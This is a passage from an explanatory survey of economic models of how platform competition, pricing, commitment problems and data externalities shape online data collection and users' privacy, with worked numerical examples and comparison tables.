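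*The Role of User Privacy Concerns in Shaping Competition Among Platforms* (Gal-Or, Gal-Or and Penmetsa, 2018) also found an uneven response. In its model, two platforms first choose how precisely to target ads and then set the fees that advertisers pay. One platform always chooses the lowest feasible level of targeting, and the other chooses a higher level. When users care less about privacy, the gap widens, and both platforms can charge advertisers more. So when users care more, the high-targeting platform reduces its targeting, while the other is already at the minimum.

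This is the reverse of Huang and Sankar's bell-curve result, but in both cases one provider stays at an end of the scale and only the other moves. Whether stronger preferences change the behaviour of the more private or the less private provider depends largely on which of them is at an end of the scale.

Gal-Or and colleagues also found that giving users more control over their information narrows the gap in targeting and lowers advertising fees. Control reduces users' privacy concerns, but the gap widens when those concerns fall without added control. Because control lowers fees, platforms may have little incentive to offer it, even though users would like it.

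### Income that depends on use

In Huang and Sankar's model, a provider earns its other income per user. Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot (2022), in *Digital Privacy*, examined a similar kind of income in a business without competitors. A usage-driven business earns money when people use its service, for example through commissions or subscriptions. A data-driven business earns money from the data its users generate. Most businesses fall in between. Facebook and Google earn from both usage and data, since people have to be active to see targeted ads.

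In a model by Fainmesser and colleagues, a business chooses what fraction of users' activity to record and how much to spend on protecting the records. Data can improve the service, but it also attracts outsiders who misuse it, and users respond to that danger by using the service less. They proved that a business whose revenue depends more on data collects at least as much of it and protects it at least as well, so strong security is poor evidence that a company collects little. Such a business spends more on security because it has more to lose if misuse drives users away.

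A business that earns only from use may still collect a lot of data. Suppose each unit of security costs 0.1 and there are no network effects. If a unit of data is worth 0.25 to the user through better service, putting these numbers into their model shows that a purely usage-driven business records nothing, while one that weights use and data equally records everything. But if a unit of data is worth 0.8 to the user, even the purely usage-driven business records 75% of activity, because the better service makes people use it more.

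Users are best off when the weight on data revenue is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the value of a unit of data to the user. When ρ is 0.25, the best weight is 20%. Users therefore do better with a business that earns mostly from use when data does little to improve the service, but a somewhat more data-driven business can serve them better when data improves the service a lot, even though it collects more.

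### A marketplace that earns commission

*The Source of Data Value* (Liu, Lu and Wang, 2026) studies a marketplace that takes a commission on sales and can also sell its customers' data to the sellers. Two competing sellers use the data to set a different price for each customer. If customers cannot refuse this use of their data, some stop buying, so the marketplace loses commission.

The sellers may pay for the data even though it reduces their sales. Let G be the change in each seller's revenue when both have the data, and T the revenue a seller loses by refusing it when its rival would then have it alone. When collection is compulsory, G is negative and T is positive, so sellers pay to avoid being left out. The marketplace gains from selling data only if its commission rate is at most

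1 + G/T.

A higher commission makes selling data less attractive for two reasons. The marketplace loses more when sales fall, and sellers keep less of their revenue, so they will pay less to protect it. In an example with a 15% commission, Amazon's rate for home and kitchen goods, G is −0.1107 and T is 0.1332. Selling data raises the marketplace's profit from 0.040 to 0.045, while the share of consumers who buy anything falls from 73% to 30%. Selling data would no longer raise the marketplace's profit if the commission were above 16.9%.

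In the example, a consumer loses 0.08 from having their data used, on a scale where a purchase is worth 0.73. If this loss rises above about 0.089, the marketplace stops collecting data. With a lower commission of 10%, it would continue until the loss reached about 0.115. More commission income therefore makes the marketplace stop collecting data sooner as consumers become more concerned about privacy.

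If consumers can refuse to share their data and still buy, the commission rate no longer matters. Nobody shares data when only one seller can use it, because consumers would not trust that seller to offer a discount large enough to cover the loss of privacy. A seller can therefore refuse the data without risking that a rival will have it, and the marketplace can profit from the data only if it raises sellers' revenue. In the example it does, and 30% of consumers agree to share their data.

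### When other income makes a provider more private

Money that does not depend on the number of users has no effect on risk in Huang and Sankar's model. If a parent company gives its search engine a fixed sum every year, the search engine receives the money whatever it does, so its best choice of risk stays the same. Income per user affects its choices, but if both providers earn an extra 0.1 per user, Δp and both risks stay the same. Competition forces the providers to spend the whole amount on quality, which rises by 0.2 units at each provider.

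A high-risk provider therefore becomes more private only if its income per user rises by more than its rival's. When it does, it also draws users away from the more private provider. This shift cancels the benefit to the average user if users' tolerances are evenly spread, and more than cancels it in the bell-curve example.

Liu and colleagues' marketplace behaves differently because its customers can leave. In Huang and Sankar's model, taking more data can send users to a rival but never reduces the total number of users. A marketplace that takes too much data loses some sales altogether, and it loses more money this way when it earns more from each sale. So income that doesn't depend on personal data is more likely to protect privacy when people can do without the service than when they can only choose between providers. This protection is weaker if collecting data also improves the service,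 because a business that wants people to use its service more then has another reason to collect data.

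## When providers can charge money instead of using data

In Huang and Sankar's model, providers cannot charge their users, so a provider that takes less data has less money to spend on quality. Many real providers can charge. An email service can sell subscriptions, and Amazon has discounted its Kindle devices by $15 or $20 for customers who accept targeted ads. *Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) studies providers that compete on both price and data use.

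### Price and disclosure

In their model, a person who uses a service gets a utility of

u = v × y(1 − y − d) − p.

Here y is how much personal information a user gives the provider, and p is the price, which is negative if the provider pays its users. Disclosure, d, is how much the provider exploits that information to make money. This includes targeting ads without passing the data on, so d is close to data-use risk.

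Here v means how much a person values the service, whereas Huang and Sankar use it for quality. Valuations are spread evenly from V⁻ to V⁺. Because v multiplies the whole bracket, someone who values the service twice as much also suffers twice as much from the same disclosure. A higher v therefore doesn't reflect a stronger preference for privacy alone.

Providers first announce their disclosure level d and then set their prices p. People choose a provider and finally decide how much information y to give it. Each person's best choice in this last step is y = (1 − d)/2. People give 0.5 to a provider that discloses nothing, less as disclosure rises, and nothing at d = 1. At this best choice of y, the service is worth v(1 − d)²/4 to a user before paying, and the provider earns p + d(1 − d)/2 from each user.

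The model assumes that providers stick to the disclosure they announce. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane defend this assumption by citing reputation and the law. For example, when the online retailer Toysmart.com went bankrupt, the US Federal Trade Commission stopped it from selling customer information that it had promised never to share.

### A single provider

A monopolist in this model does best by serving everybody, so it charges the most that the least interested person will pay, V⁻(1 − d)²/4. Adding the income from data and maximising the total gives

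d = (1 − V⁻)/(2 − V⁻) if V⁻ is below 1, and d = 0 otherwise.

| | V⁻ = 0.5 | V⁻ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Information from each user | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Price | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| Data income per user | 0.111 | 0.069 |
| Total income per user | 0.167 | 0.208 |

When the lowest valuation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, disclosure halves even without a rival. Disclosure reduces what people will pay, and the provider loses more revenue from this when people would otherwise pay a lot. A provider may therefore start using less data simply because it can charge more.

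### Two providers

As in Huang and Sankar's model, two providers that used the same amount of data would compete away their profits, so they usually choose different levels of disclosure. People with high valuations go to the low-disclosure provider, and everyone else goes to its rival. Depending on the range of valuations, there are three kinds of equilibrium:

- When valuations are low and fairly similar, both providers use data, and both usually pay their users.
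- When valuations are higher or more varied, the low-disclosure provider uses no data and usually charges a price, while its rival uses data and pays its users.
- When even the lowest valuation is high, at least (1 + V⁺)/2, neither provider uses data. Both charge nothing and earn nothing.

The third case is a free service with complete privacy, but it can survive only because the model sets the providers' costs to zero.

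In this model, a provider pays its users only when it faces competition. The high-disclosure provider has to compensate people for choosing the worse service, and its data income lets it do so. It also earns more than the low-disclosure provider when valuations are low. When valuations are high, people will pay more to avoid disclosure than their data is worth, and the low-disclosure provider usually earns more.

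Competition generally reduces total disclosure, which counts both how much information people give and how far providers exploit it. If valuations run from 0.5 to 0.8, a monopolist's disclosure is 0.33. With two providers, the formulas give 0.35 for one and 0.08 for the other. The first is about as intrusive as the monopolist, but 41% of people use the second, so total disclosure falls from 0.111 to 0.082.

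There is an exception when the lowest valuation is slightly above 1. If valuations run from 1.05 to 1.3, a monopolist uses no data. With two providers, one still uses none, but the other sets its disclosure at 0.12 and attracts 18% of users by paying them.

### When fiercer competition increases data use

Competition is stronger when people's valuations are more similar, because the providers have less room to specialise. The average valuation is the same in both columns of this table.

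| | Valuations from 0.5 to 0.8 | Valuations from 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, low-disclosure provider | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Disclosure, high-disclosure provider | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Price, low-disclosure provider | −0.023 | −0.082 |
| Price, high-disclosure provider | −0.095 | −0.103 |
| Total disclosure | 0.082 | 0.095 |

Fiercer competition raises total disclosure by 16%. Users benefit through larger payments, and the low-disclosure provider funds its payments by using much more data. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane explain that providers under pressure give up whichever source of income is worth less to them. They give up income from prices when people will pay little for the service, but if people will pay a lot, they give up income from data, and fiercer competition reduces disclosure.

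Another version of the model is based on Hotelling's street. Everyone values the service equally, but each person leans towards one provider for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as its design. Competition is fiercer when the cost of walking the whole street, w, is lower. (The paper's symbol for this cost is t, but it is not a privacy valuation.) Both providers choose the monopolist's level of disclosure, whatever w is.

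This happens because each provider picks the level of disclosure that maximizes the total value of the service and its data, and uses the price to compete for users. If everyone's valuation is 0.8, that level is 0.17. Halving w from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts the price from 0.03 to −0.02, so providers pay users instead of charging them, but disclosure does not change.

### Separating privacy from the value of the service

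None of these results directly tests the claim that stronger privacy preferences reduce data use, because the model has no separate measure of those preferences. We can add one by replacing d in the utility formula with gd, where g is how much people mind disclosure. The solution is then the same as if every valuation had been multiplied by g, except that disclosure and prices must be divided by g afterwards.

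When valuations again range from 0.5 to 0.8, raising g from 1 to 1.25 reduces a monopolist's disclosure from 0.33 to 0.22. With two providers, disclosure falls from 0.35 to 0.26 at the high-disclosure provider and from 0.08 to zero at the low-disclosure one. The low-disclosure provider also switches from paying its users to charging them 0.02. Total disclosure falls by almost half.

In this example, stronger privacy preferences make both providers use less data, as Huang and Sankar claim, but for a different reason. In their model, users demand more quality in return for their data. Here, disclosure reduces what people will pay and makes them share less information, so charging money becomes the better way to earn.

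### Data, subscription or both

In Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's model, each provider offers a single plan. *Competing for cookies* (Markovich and Yehezkel, 2025) allows three business models: a free plan that uses data, a subscription that doesn't, or a hybrid that offers both. Meta uses the hybrid model in Europe, where it offers a paid option alongside its free one.

A user's utility is

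v + βn − k − p,

where v is now the basic benefit of the service, n is the share of people who use the same provider, and β is the strength of the network effect. The network effect may come from other people's data, as when a navigation app learns about traffic from its users' phones. The privacy cost k applies only if the provider uses the person's data, and it varies evenly from 0 to 1. The provider earns α from each user whose data it uses. (This is unrelated to Huang and Sankar's α.)

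An established provider picks its business model first, and an entrant responds. The established provider's one advantage is that people expect everyone else to join it whenever that is a possible outcome.

Without an entrant, the established provider can charge v + β for a subscription. The main version of the model assumes that the network effect is too weak to get the most privacy-sensitive people onto a free plan. In that version, the provider adds a free plan only if α is greater than v + β. People whose privacy cost is below the subscription price then choose the free plan.

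Now suppose the established provider offers both plans and faces an entrant. The most attractive thing the entrant can offer is a private service at no charge. Since people expect to be alone there, it is worth v to them. The established provider's subscription is worth v + β − p, so its price can be at most β. At this price it keeps the whole market. People with a privacy cost below β choose the free plan, so a share β of users have their data used, and the provider earns

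αβ + (1 − β)β.

If β is 0.3 and α is 0.8, 30% of people use the free plan and 70% pay 0.3 each, so the incumbent earns a total of 0.45 from both plans. It could instead offer only a subscription and leave the data plan to the entrant. This avoids competing for every user and earns more when network effects are weak.

### How competition changes data use

The next table shows the share of people whose data a provider uses when the basic benefit is 0.6. The last column uses an extended version of the model, in which privacy costs range from 0 to 1.25 instead of from 0 to 1.

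| Network effect, value of data | One provider | With an entrant | With an entrant and higher privacy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, α = 0.6 | 0% | 44% | 45% |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.8 | 70% | 44% | 45% |
| β = 0.3, α = 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| β = 0.3, α = 1.2 | 90% | 30% | 24% |

The two middle rows differ only in the network effect. When it is weak, the single provider already offers a data plan, and competition reduces data use by making subscriptions cheaper. When the network effect is strong, the single provider earns more by charging everybody than by offering a data plan. An entrant would force the subscription price down from 0.9 to 0.3, which would make using some people's data worthwhile.

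But a weak network effect doesn't guarantee that competition protects privacy, as the first row shows. In the main version of the model, competition reduces data use only if α is greater than v + β. Stronger network effects raise this threshold, making competition more likely to increase data use.

When network effects are very strong, an entrant can cause the provider to switch from using nobody's data to using everybody's. Suppose β is 1.2 and α is 1.5. Without an entrant, the provider charges everyone 1.8 and uses nobody's data. An entrant limits the price to 1.2, but data still earns 1.5 per user, so the provider makes the service free and uses everybody's data.

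In another abstract of the same paper, Markovich and Yehezkel report the opposite, that competition can move the established provider from using data to charging for subscriptions when people benefit greatly from each other's data. The formulas in the full paper support the pattern described above rather than this one.

In the first two rows, the entrant offers the data plan and the established provider sells the subscription. Stronger privacy preferences have little effect on how many people choose each plan. When privacy preferences strengthen by a quarter, the subscription provider raises its price from 0.45 to 0.58, and slightly more people choose the data plan. Without a network effect, the market would split in half however much people minded having their data used. A private provider may respond to stronger preferences by charging more for privacy rather than by serving more people.

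In the last two rows, the threat of the free alternative keeps the subscription price at 0.3. Because the price doesn't rise when people mind data use more, some switch to the private plan, and data use falls. Each plan either uses a person's data or does not, so the fall comes entirely from people changing plans, and the free plan becomes no more private.

### Banning the hybrid model or capping its price

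Whether banning the hybrid model would reduce data use also depends on network effects. Under a ban, one provider sells subscriptions and the other offers a free data plan. The share of people whose data a provider uses then falls if β is above 0.25 and rises if β is below it. For example, the share falls from 30% to 12.5% when β is 0.3 and α is 0.8, but rises from 10% to 44% when β is 0.1 and α is 2. Users are worse off in both cases because the subscription costs more and they lose contact with people on the other service.

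However, the hybrid model also helps the established provider keep rivals out. Markovich and Yehezkel assume that the two services are equally good, but acknowledge that a ban could help users by letting in a better entrant.

In Kellogg Insight's *Free or Paid Subscription?* (2025), Markovich suggests that capping subscription prices may protect privacy better than banning a business model. In the hybrid case, people choose the free plan if they value their privacy at less than the subscription price, so a cap of 0.2 instead of 0.3 would reduce the share on the free plan from 30% to 20%. The lower cap would not help people who cannot or will not pay that price.

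### AI platforms and people who will not pay

*Business strategy and regulation of generative AI firms*, a 2024 working paper by Llanes and Madio, models a monopoly AI platform. As Markovich and Yehezkel describe it, the platform can charge for its service, earn money through data and the quality of its algorithm, or offer both a free and a paid version. Users differ in how much they will pay, and some will use only the free version. In Markovich and Yehezkel's own model, users differ in their privacy costs instead. Someone may therefore choose a free plan because they have little money to spend, even if they care a great deal about privacy.

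*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) also models a monopoly AI platform, which sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan. Adding plans with some advertising lets the platform charge more for an unchanged ad-free plan, because subscribers find the cheaper plans less attractive. Compared with a subscription-only platform, some people on the plan with the most advertising are better off, but those on the other plans are worse off. The model concerns exposure to ads, which need not rely on personal data. Still, it gives reason to doubt that adding a free plan leaves paying users unaffected.

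### A service that has to stay free

If most people will not pay, a provider may have to keep its price at zero. Paying people to use a service is also difficult. Natvik and Tangerås (2024) show that payments can attract people who use the service only for the money. Their activity reveals little about their real interests, which makes the data less useful for advertising. The best price may therefore be exactly zero, even for a platform that would otherwise want to pay its users.

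Solving Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's formulas again with the price fixed at zero gives a monopolist's disclosure level of 0.5, however much people value the service. Disclosure no longer reduces the price it can charge, so the monopolist limits disclosure only because people respond by sharing less information.

Competition has a much larger effect. In the version with the street, both providers choose the disclosure at which

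2w(1 − 2d) = vd(1 − d)².

The table compares this with the case in which providers can set any price. Everyone's valuation is 0.8, and w starts at 0.10.

| Disclosure by each provider | Any price allowed | Price fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Fiercer competition (w halves) | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| People mind disclosure 25% more | 0 | 0.18 |

Providers of free services use more data than those that charge, but stronger competition makes them use less because they can't compete by cutting prices. Competition may therefore improve privacy more in markets where services must be free than in markets where providers can charge.

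Stronger privacy preferences reduce data use less when services are free. Providers that can charge stop using data altogether and raise their price from 0.03 to 0.10, while free providers cut disclosure by only a fifth because they have no other source of income. The difference is unusually large here because a valuation of 0.8 is close to the point where data stops being worthwhile. At other valuations, providers that can charge and use some data also reduce it by a larger proportion than free providers do.

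This model leaves out competition on quality. In Huang and Sankar's model, a free provider can also use quality to keep people who would otherwise leave over privacy.

Strict limits on data use could also end the free service. *Value Creation by Ad-Funded Platforms* shows that restricting data use can lead a platform to replace advertising with fees, and that this can leave consumers worse off. A subscription gives privacy to people who can afford it, but if it replaces the free plan, people who can't may lose the service.

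## Models in which the effect weakens or fails

In Huang and Sankar's model, as in Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's, users know how much data each provider uses, providers keep their promises, and one person's data reveals nothing about anyone else. Stronger privacy preferences can have much less effect when one of these assumptions fails.

### When providers cannot bind themselves

Kox, Straathof and Zwart (2014), in *Targeted advertising, platform competition and privacy*, worked out what happens when websites can break a privacy promise without their users noticing. Their websites charge users a price and also sell advertising. They compete around a circle, which is Hotelling's street with its ends joined, and each user visits one site. Events happen in this order:

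1. Each website sets its price and decides for what share of its users it will collect personal data.
2. It sells one ad per user. Advertisers can check whether the website really targeted the ad.
3. Users see the prices but not the data collection. They guess how much each site collects, then choose a site.

Because users can only guess, a website that secretly collects more data loses nobody. By targeting everyone instead of no one, it gains

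market share × (value of a targeted ad − average value of an untargeted ad).

This is always positive, so every website targets all its users. The users can work this out too, and they expect it.

For example, suppose there are two websites and a perfectly matched ad earns 1. Without personal data, a website shows everybody the ad that suits its most typical user. This earns 0.75 per user on average, but only 0.5 from users halfway between the sites. If travelling the whole circle costs 2, the formulas give these results:

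| | Price | Ad income per user | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither website targets | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 each |
| One website targets secretly | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 for that website |
| Both target, and users expect it | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 each |

Both websites would earn more if neither targeted ads. Targeting raises ad income by 0.25 for the average user but by 0.5 for users halfway between the websites. The websites therefore compete harder for those users, and the price falls by 0.5, more than the average gain in ad income.

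If the average user's loss from targeting doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, both websites still target everyone, because this loss doesn't affect their profit from secret targeting. The lower price more than made up for the loss of privacy at 0.3, but it doesn't at 0.6. Switching sites doesn't help users, since they expect the same treatment from the other site.

A legal cap on targeting holds the websites to a limit they cannot commit to on their own. In the example, a complete ban raises each website's profit from 0.50 to 0.625. Users gain from the ban only if their average loss from targeting is above 0.5, but users and websites taken together gain if it is above 0.25. If the average loss is between 0.25 and 0.5, the ban helps the websites but makes users worse off.

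When users differ in how much they dislike targeting, Kox and colleagues favour a rule that lets each website offer two plans with different limits on targeting, with the regulator enforcing those limits. AT&T sold something similar in 2013, taking $29 off the monthly bill of internet customers who let it use their browsing for ads. In the example, if users' losses from targeting range evenly from 0 to 1, 29% pay 0.15 for a targeted plan and the rest pay 0.44 for a plan with no targeting. If the losses range from 0 to 2, only 15% choose the targeted plan. So when the regulator enforces the limits, stronger privacy preferences again reduce data use, although they do so by moving users to the plan with no targeting.

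Websites may also keep their promises without a regulator, because they want users to come back. *Privacy Protection and Consumer Retention* (2018) models consumers who learn from experience what visiting a website is worth to them. In its example, a website that targets secretly earns an extra 0.125 until users find out. If both sites then end up targeting everyone, it earns 0.125 less than before in every later period. Restraint can therefore be more profitable if users find out quickly and the website expects to stay in business for long. It is less profitable for a company close to bankruptcy, whose user data may be one of the few things it has left to sell. Reputation also works badly when harm is hard to trace, since someone who starts getting spam rarely knows which website passed on their address.

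### When users cannot tell good practice from bad

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot recognise a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only an average price for any car, so the owners of good cars stop selling. *Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) applied the argument to websites. A site that respects privacy gives up the income from selling data, but attracts no extra visitors if users can't tell it apart from other sites.

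Vila and colleagues then let users test a site, for example by reading its policy, at a cost of T. A user gets a benefit B from using a site but loses V if it violates their privacy. Testing lets the user avoid abusive sites. If nobody tests, every site does better by selling data. If everybody tests, no site does. In between is a point at which users do equally well whether or not they test, and there

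share of abusive sites = T/(V − B).

Suppose B is 3 and T is 0.5. When V rises from 5 to 7, the share of abusive sites falls from 25% to 12.5%. The share of users who test stays the same, because it depends only on what sites earn from each choice. But if V is below 3, users gain something even from an abusive site, so they don't test, and every site sells data. A rise in V from 1 to 2 therefore doesn't change the share of abusive sites.

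Sites can also make testing harder, for instance by writing obscure policies. If they double T to 1 while V rises from 5 to 7, the share of abusive sites stays at 25%, so the stronger preference has no effect.

A real market might not settle at this point. When most sites behave well, users stop checking. Sites then start selling data, and users start checking again. Vila and colleagues see some evidence of such a cycle in the late 1990s, when widespread abuse made people pay attention to privacy. Privacy policies then became more common, and a 2002 survey found that sites' practices had improved.

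Cooper, in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel*, points out that sites with good privacy practices have not solved the problem by advertising them, although in theory they should be able to. The best site would advertise first, the second-best would follow so as not to look worse than it is, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. In practice, IKEA advertises the low price of its Billy bookcase but not what it does with the buyer's data. Part of the reason is that consumers may not believe claims about privacy, and they have grounds for doubt. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, examined 249 policies and found that 27% claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline, but that these policies were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements.

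The economist Joseph Farrell described a market that stays stuck with poor privacy because too few users respond to privacy policies. Users who expect poor policies don't bother to read them, so providers gain nothing by improving them. Suppose that better privacy would cost a provider 8% of its revenue per user but would attract 20% more users if everybody compared policies. The improvement pays only if at least 43% of people compare them. If 5% do, the provider gains just 1% more users. Even if people cared more about privacy, so that the improvement would attract 30% more users if everybody compared policies, the actual gain would be only 1.5%, and the provider would still earn more by changing nothing.

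Blankertz (2020), in *How competition impacts data privacy*, points out that understanding even one privacy policy takes considerable effort, and a person's privacy depends on a great many of them. She cites research in which internet users valued an item of their browsing history at about €7, while advertisers could buy access to such data for as little as $0.0005. A provider could hardly learn from a price that low how much its users care about privacy. The gap does not prove that the market has failed, however, because people may overstate what their data is worth to them.

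However, not everybody has to read the policies. A journalist or an auditor can test a site once on behalf of millions of people, and a label can let people compare two apps at a glance. In Vila and colleagues' formula, halving T halves the share of abusive sites. Labels work only if somebody checks that they are true, and Marotta-Wurgler's findings suggest that a provider's own claim of compliance is not enough.

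### When other people's data reveals yours

Even users who know exactly what a provider does may gain little from protecting their data, because the provider can also learn about them from other people's data. This effect is called the data externality. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with two users whose characteristics are correlated. They measure leaked information as the reduction in the platform's squared error in guessing a user's characteristics. With their basic numbers, this ranges from 0, when the platform has no data, to 1, when it knows the user perfectly. Each user's data is a noisy measure of that user, so sharing it does not reveal everything.

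If the correlation between the users is 0.9, the platform learns this much about Ann:

| Who shares data | Information leaked about Ann |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the other user, Ben | 0.41 |
| Only Ann | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Ann prevents a leak of 0.50 by keeping her data to herself if Ben does the same, but only 0.22 if Ben shares his.

Suppose a unit of information is worth 1 to the platform and each user would pay 2 to keep it private. Sharing is wasteful because the users lose more than the platform gains. But once Ben shares, Ann will accept 0.44 (2 × 0.22) for her data, and Ben will do the same once Ann shares. The platform therefore pays 0.89 in total for information worth 1.25 to it. Each user loses 1.25 worth of privacy and receives 0.44, a net loss of 0.81. Ann would lose the same 0.81 by refusing, because Ben's data would still reveal information about her.

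For two users with the same privacy valuation, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that both share until that valuation exceeds

4/(2 − ρ²)²,

where ρ is the correlation. The threshold is 1 when the users are unrelated, 2.82 when the correlation is 0.9, and 4 when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.9, a rise in the valuation from 1.5 to 2.5 does not reduce data use at all. It only raises the payment to each user from 0.33 to 0.55. Above 2.82, sharing stops completely.

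Free services seldom pay money for data, but Acemoglu and colleagues count the service itself as compensation. On this reading, when users care more about privacy, the platform offers a better service in return for the same data. In Huang and Sankar's model, by contrast, both service quality and data use fall.

The problem grows with the number of users. If the platform already has data from a very large group in which every pair has a correlation of 0.9, one more person's data adds only about 0.01 to what it knows about that person. Somebody with a privacy valuation of 2 would sell that data for 0.02. Bonatti describes the general result that the cost of acquiring each person's data vanishes as the market grows, while the gains from having everybody's data remain.

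The effect can also weaken when users' privacy preferences differ. Suppose Ben's privacy valuation is 0.5, so he is always willing to sell his data. If Ann's is above about 2.2, the platform stops buying her data but still learns 0.41 about her from Ben's. This is about 65% of what it would learn if both shared, and raising Ann's valuation further does not reduce it. Acemoglu and colleagues treat such differences as the main source of harm. They note that Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) reached a similar conclusion about excessive sharing in a model where all consumers are alike.

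Acting together could protect users better than acting alone. At the price of 0.44, a joint refusal by Ann and Ben is also stable, because whoever shared first would lose 1.00 worth of privacy. But the model assumes that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. To break a joint refusal, the platform would have to pay one user 1.00 and the other 0.44, a total of 1.44, which is more than the 1.25 that the data is worth. *Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) draws on experiments in which groups cooperate far more than standard theory predicts, particularly when members can talk to each other or punish those who don't contribute. Two people can easily agree not to share, but it would be much harder for a billion users who have never met.

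The size of the problem also depends on what the provider wants to know. Other people's searches reveal a lot about which restaurants are popular in a town but little about one person's medical worries. The externality can also be positive, as when other people's data helps a provider recommend better products. Bonatti reports that a platform whose clients want data to set personal prices may do best by passing on only combined figures for the whole market. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy in which an intermediary transforms each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others.

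### When competition is weak

More competition does not necessarily solve the problem of correlated data. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make users and platforms worse off overall. Bonatti also notes that people can give the same data to several firms, so a firm gains little by bidding for data that its rivals will also hold. In Fallah, Jordan and colleagues' *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024), platforms add random noise to a user's data before they sell it. Extra platforms benefit the buyer of the data but not necessarily the user, who joins all of them and loses some privacy to each.

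Competition does reduce data collection in Dimakopoulos and Sudaric's *Privacy and Platform Competition* (2018). Two free platforms each decide how much data a person must provide to use the service. More data makes people more likely to click on ads and may make the ads less annoying. Users are spread along one Hotelling street and advertisers along another. Let wᵤ be the cost of walking the users' street and wₐ the cost of walking the advertisers'. As before, a higher cost means weaker competition.

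In equilibrium, each platform sets its data requirement so that, for one more unit of data,

extra privacy cost = ½ × extra chance of a click × (a + wᵤ)/(q − wₐ) + ½ × fall in annoyance,

where a is a user's annoyance from each ad and q is the chance of a click. The efficient amount, which maximises the combined gains of users, advertisers and platforms, satisfies the same equation without the fraction. Platforms therefore collect too much data when the fraction is above 1 and too little when it is below 1.

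Weaker competition for either users or advertisers raises the fraction of users' data that a platform demands. Users put up with larger demands when they are reluctant to leave. Competition for advertisers matters because a platform that demands more data loses some users, which drives away advertisers. If advertisers are more attached to the platform, fewer of them leave, so the platform loses less by demanding more data.

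The table below is for a model in which ads do not annoy users, a user who provides d units of data loses 0.2d² in privacy, and the chance of a click is 0.4 + 0.4√d.

| | Data each platform requires | Efficient amount |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (wᵤ = 0.5, wₐ = 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stronger competition for users (wᵤ = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Weaker competition for users (wᵤ = 1) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
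| Weaker competition for advertisers (wₐ = 0.13) | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Privacy cost 25% higher | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In this example, 0.37 is less than the efficient amount of data, even though users would rather provide none, because the efficient amount also takes advertisers' gains into account. Dimakopoulos and Sudaric prove that platforms always collect more than users would choose, so whether a market collects too much depends on whose interests we count.

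Users' privacy preferences still affect data collection here when competition is weak. A 25% rise in the privacy cost reduces collection by about 12% both at the starting point and when wᵤ is 1, though platforms collect more data in the second, less competitive case. If wᵤ doubles to 1 while the privacy cost rises by 25%, each platform requires 0.49 units of data, up from 0.37. Users could therefore come to care more about privacy and still give up more data if they also became more dependent on one platform, for instance because of network effects.

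If the platforms could charge or pay users, they would collect the efficient amount of data. That amount would not depend on how strong the competition was, just as it does not in the street version of Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's model.

### When the market supplies the right amount of privacy

O'Brien and Smith (2014), in *Privacy in Online Markets*, assume that sellers keep their promises and that users understand them. Under these assumptions, a market with many competing sellers can work perfectly. Suppose a service costs 0.80 per user to supply and a user's data is worth 0.50 to the seller. Competition lowers the price to 0.80 for a private version and 0.30 for a version that uses data. People choose the private version if the harm to them from data use exceeds 0.50, which is exactly when the harm outweighs the value of the data. If the harm is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across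 users, half choose privacy. If the harm rises by 25% for everyone, 60% do.

The result changes when prices cannot fall below zero. If the service costs 0.30 to supply, the version that uses data should be priced at −0.20, but a seller that paid its users would attract people who sign up many times under different names. At a price of zero, the discount for giving up data is 0.30 instead of 0.50. People who would lose between 0.30 and 0.50 from data use now choose privacy, although their data is worth more than the harm, so the market supplies too much privacy.

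Taken literally, this suggests that if a service costs almost nothing to supply, a private version should also be free, and everyone who minds data use at all should choose it. Real free services don't look much like this. The example has no fixed costs and no competition on quality, so a provider cannot use its revenue from data to build a better service than its private rival, the way it does in Huang and Sankar's model.

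A monopolist can also supply the right amount of privacy. If data use costs every user 0.30 and earns the seller 0.20, the seller earns more by not using the data, because it can charge 0.30 more and keep the same customers. O'Brien and Smith prove that the seller's interests match its users' whenever demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, some people do not buy, and the price is above its lower limit.

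When preferences follow a bell-shaped distribution, a monopolist supplies too little privacy only if the people who value the service most also tend to care most about privacy. Those people would stay anyway, so the seller responds more to less enthusiastic users, who mind data use less. A minimum price makes undersupply of privacy more likely, but in O'Brien and Smith's simulations undersupply occurs fairly rarely and has small effects.

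### What each model predicts when privacy valuation rises

Several of these models predict that data use will not change until the value people place on privacy passes a threshold. People could therefore care a great deal about privacy, and increasingly so, while services use as much data as before. In the table, "derived" means the authors obtain the prediction themselves, and "inferred" means it follows from their equations or argument but they do not state it.

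| Model | Effect of a higher privacy valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Sankar, even tolerances | Both providers use less data | Derived |
| Kox and colleagues, promises not enforceable | None: websites target everyone | Inferred |
| Kox and colleagues, regulator enforces two plans | More people choose the private plan | Inferred |
| Vila and colleagues | None at low valuations, then fewer abusive sites | Inferred |
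| Farrell | None unless enough users compare policies | Inferred |
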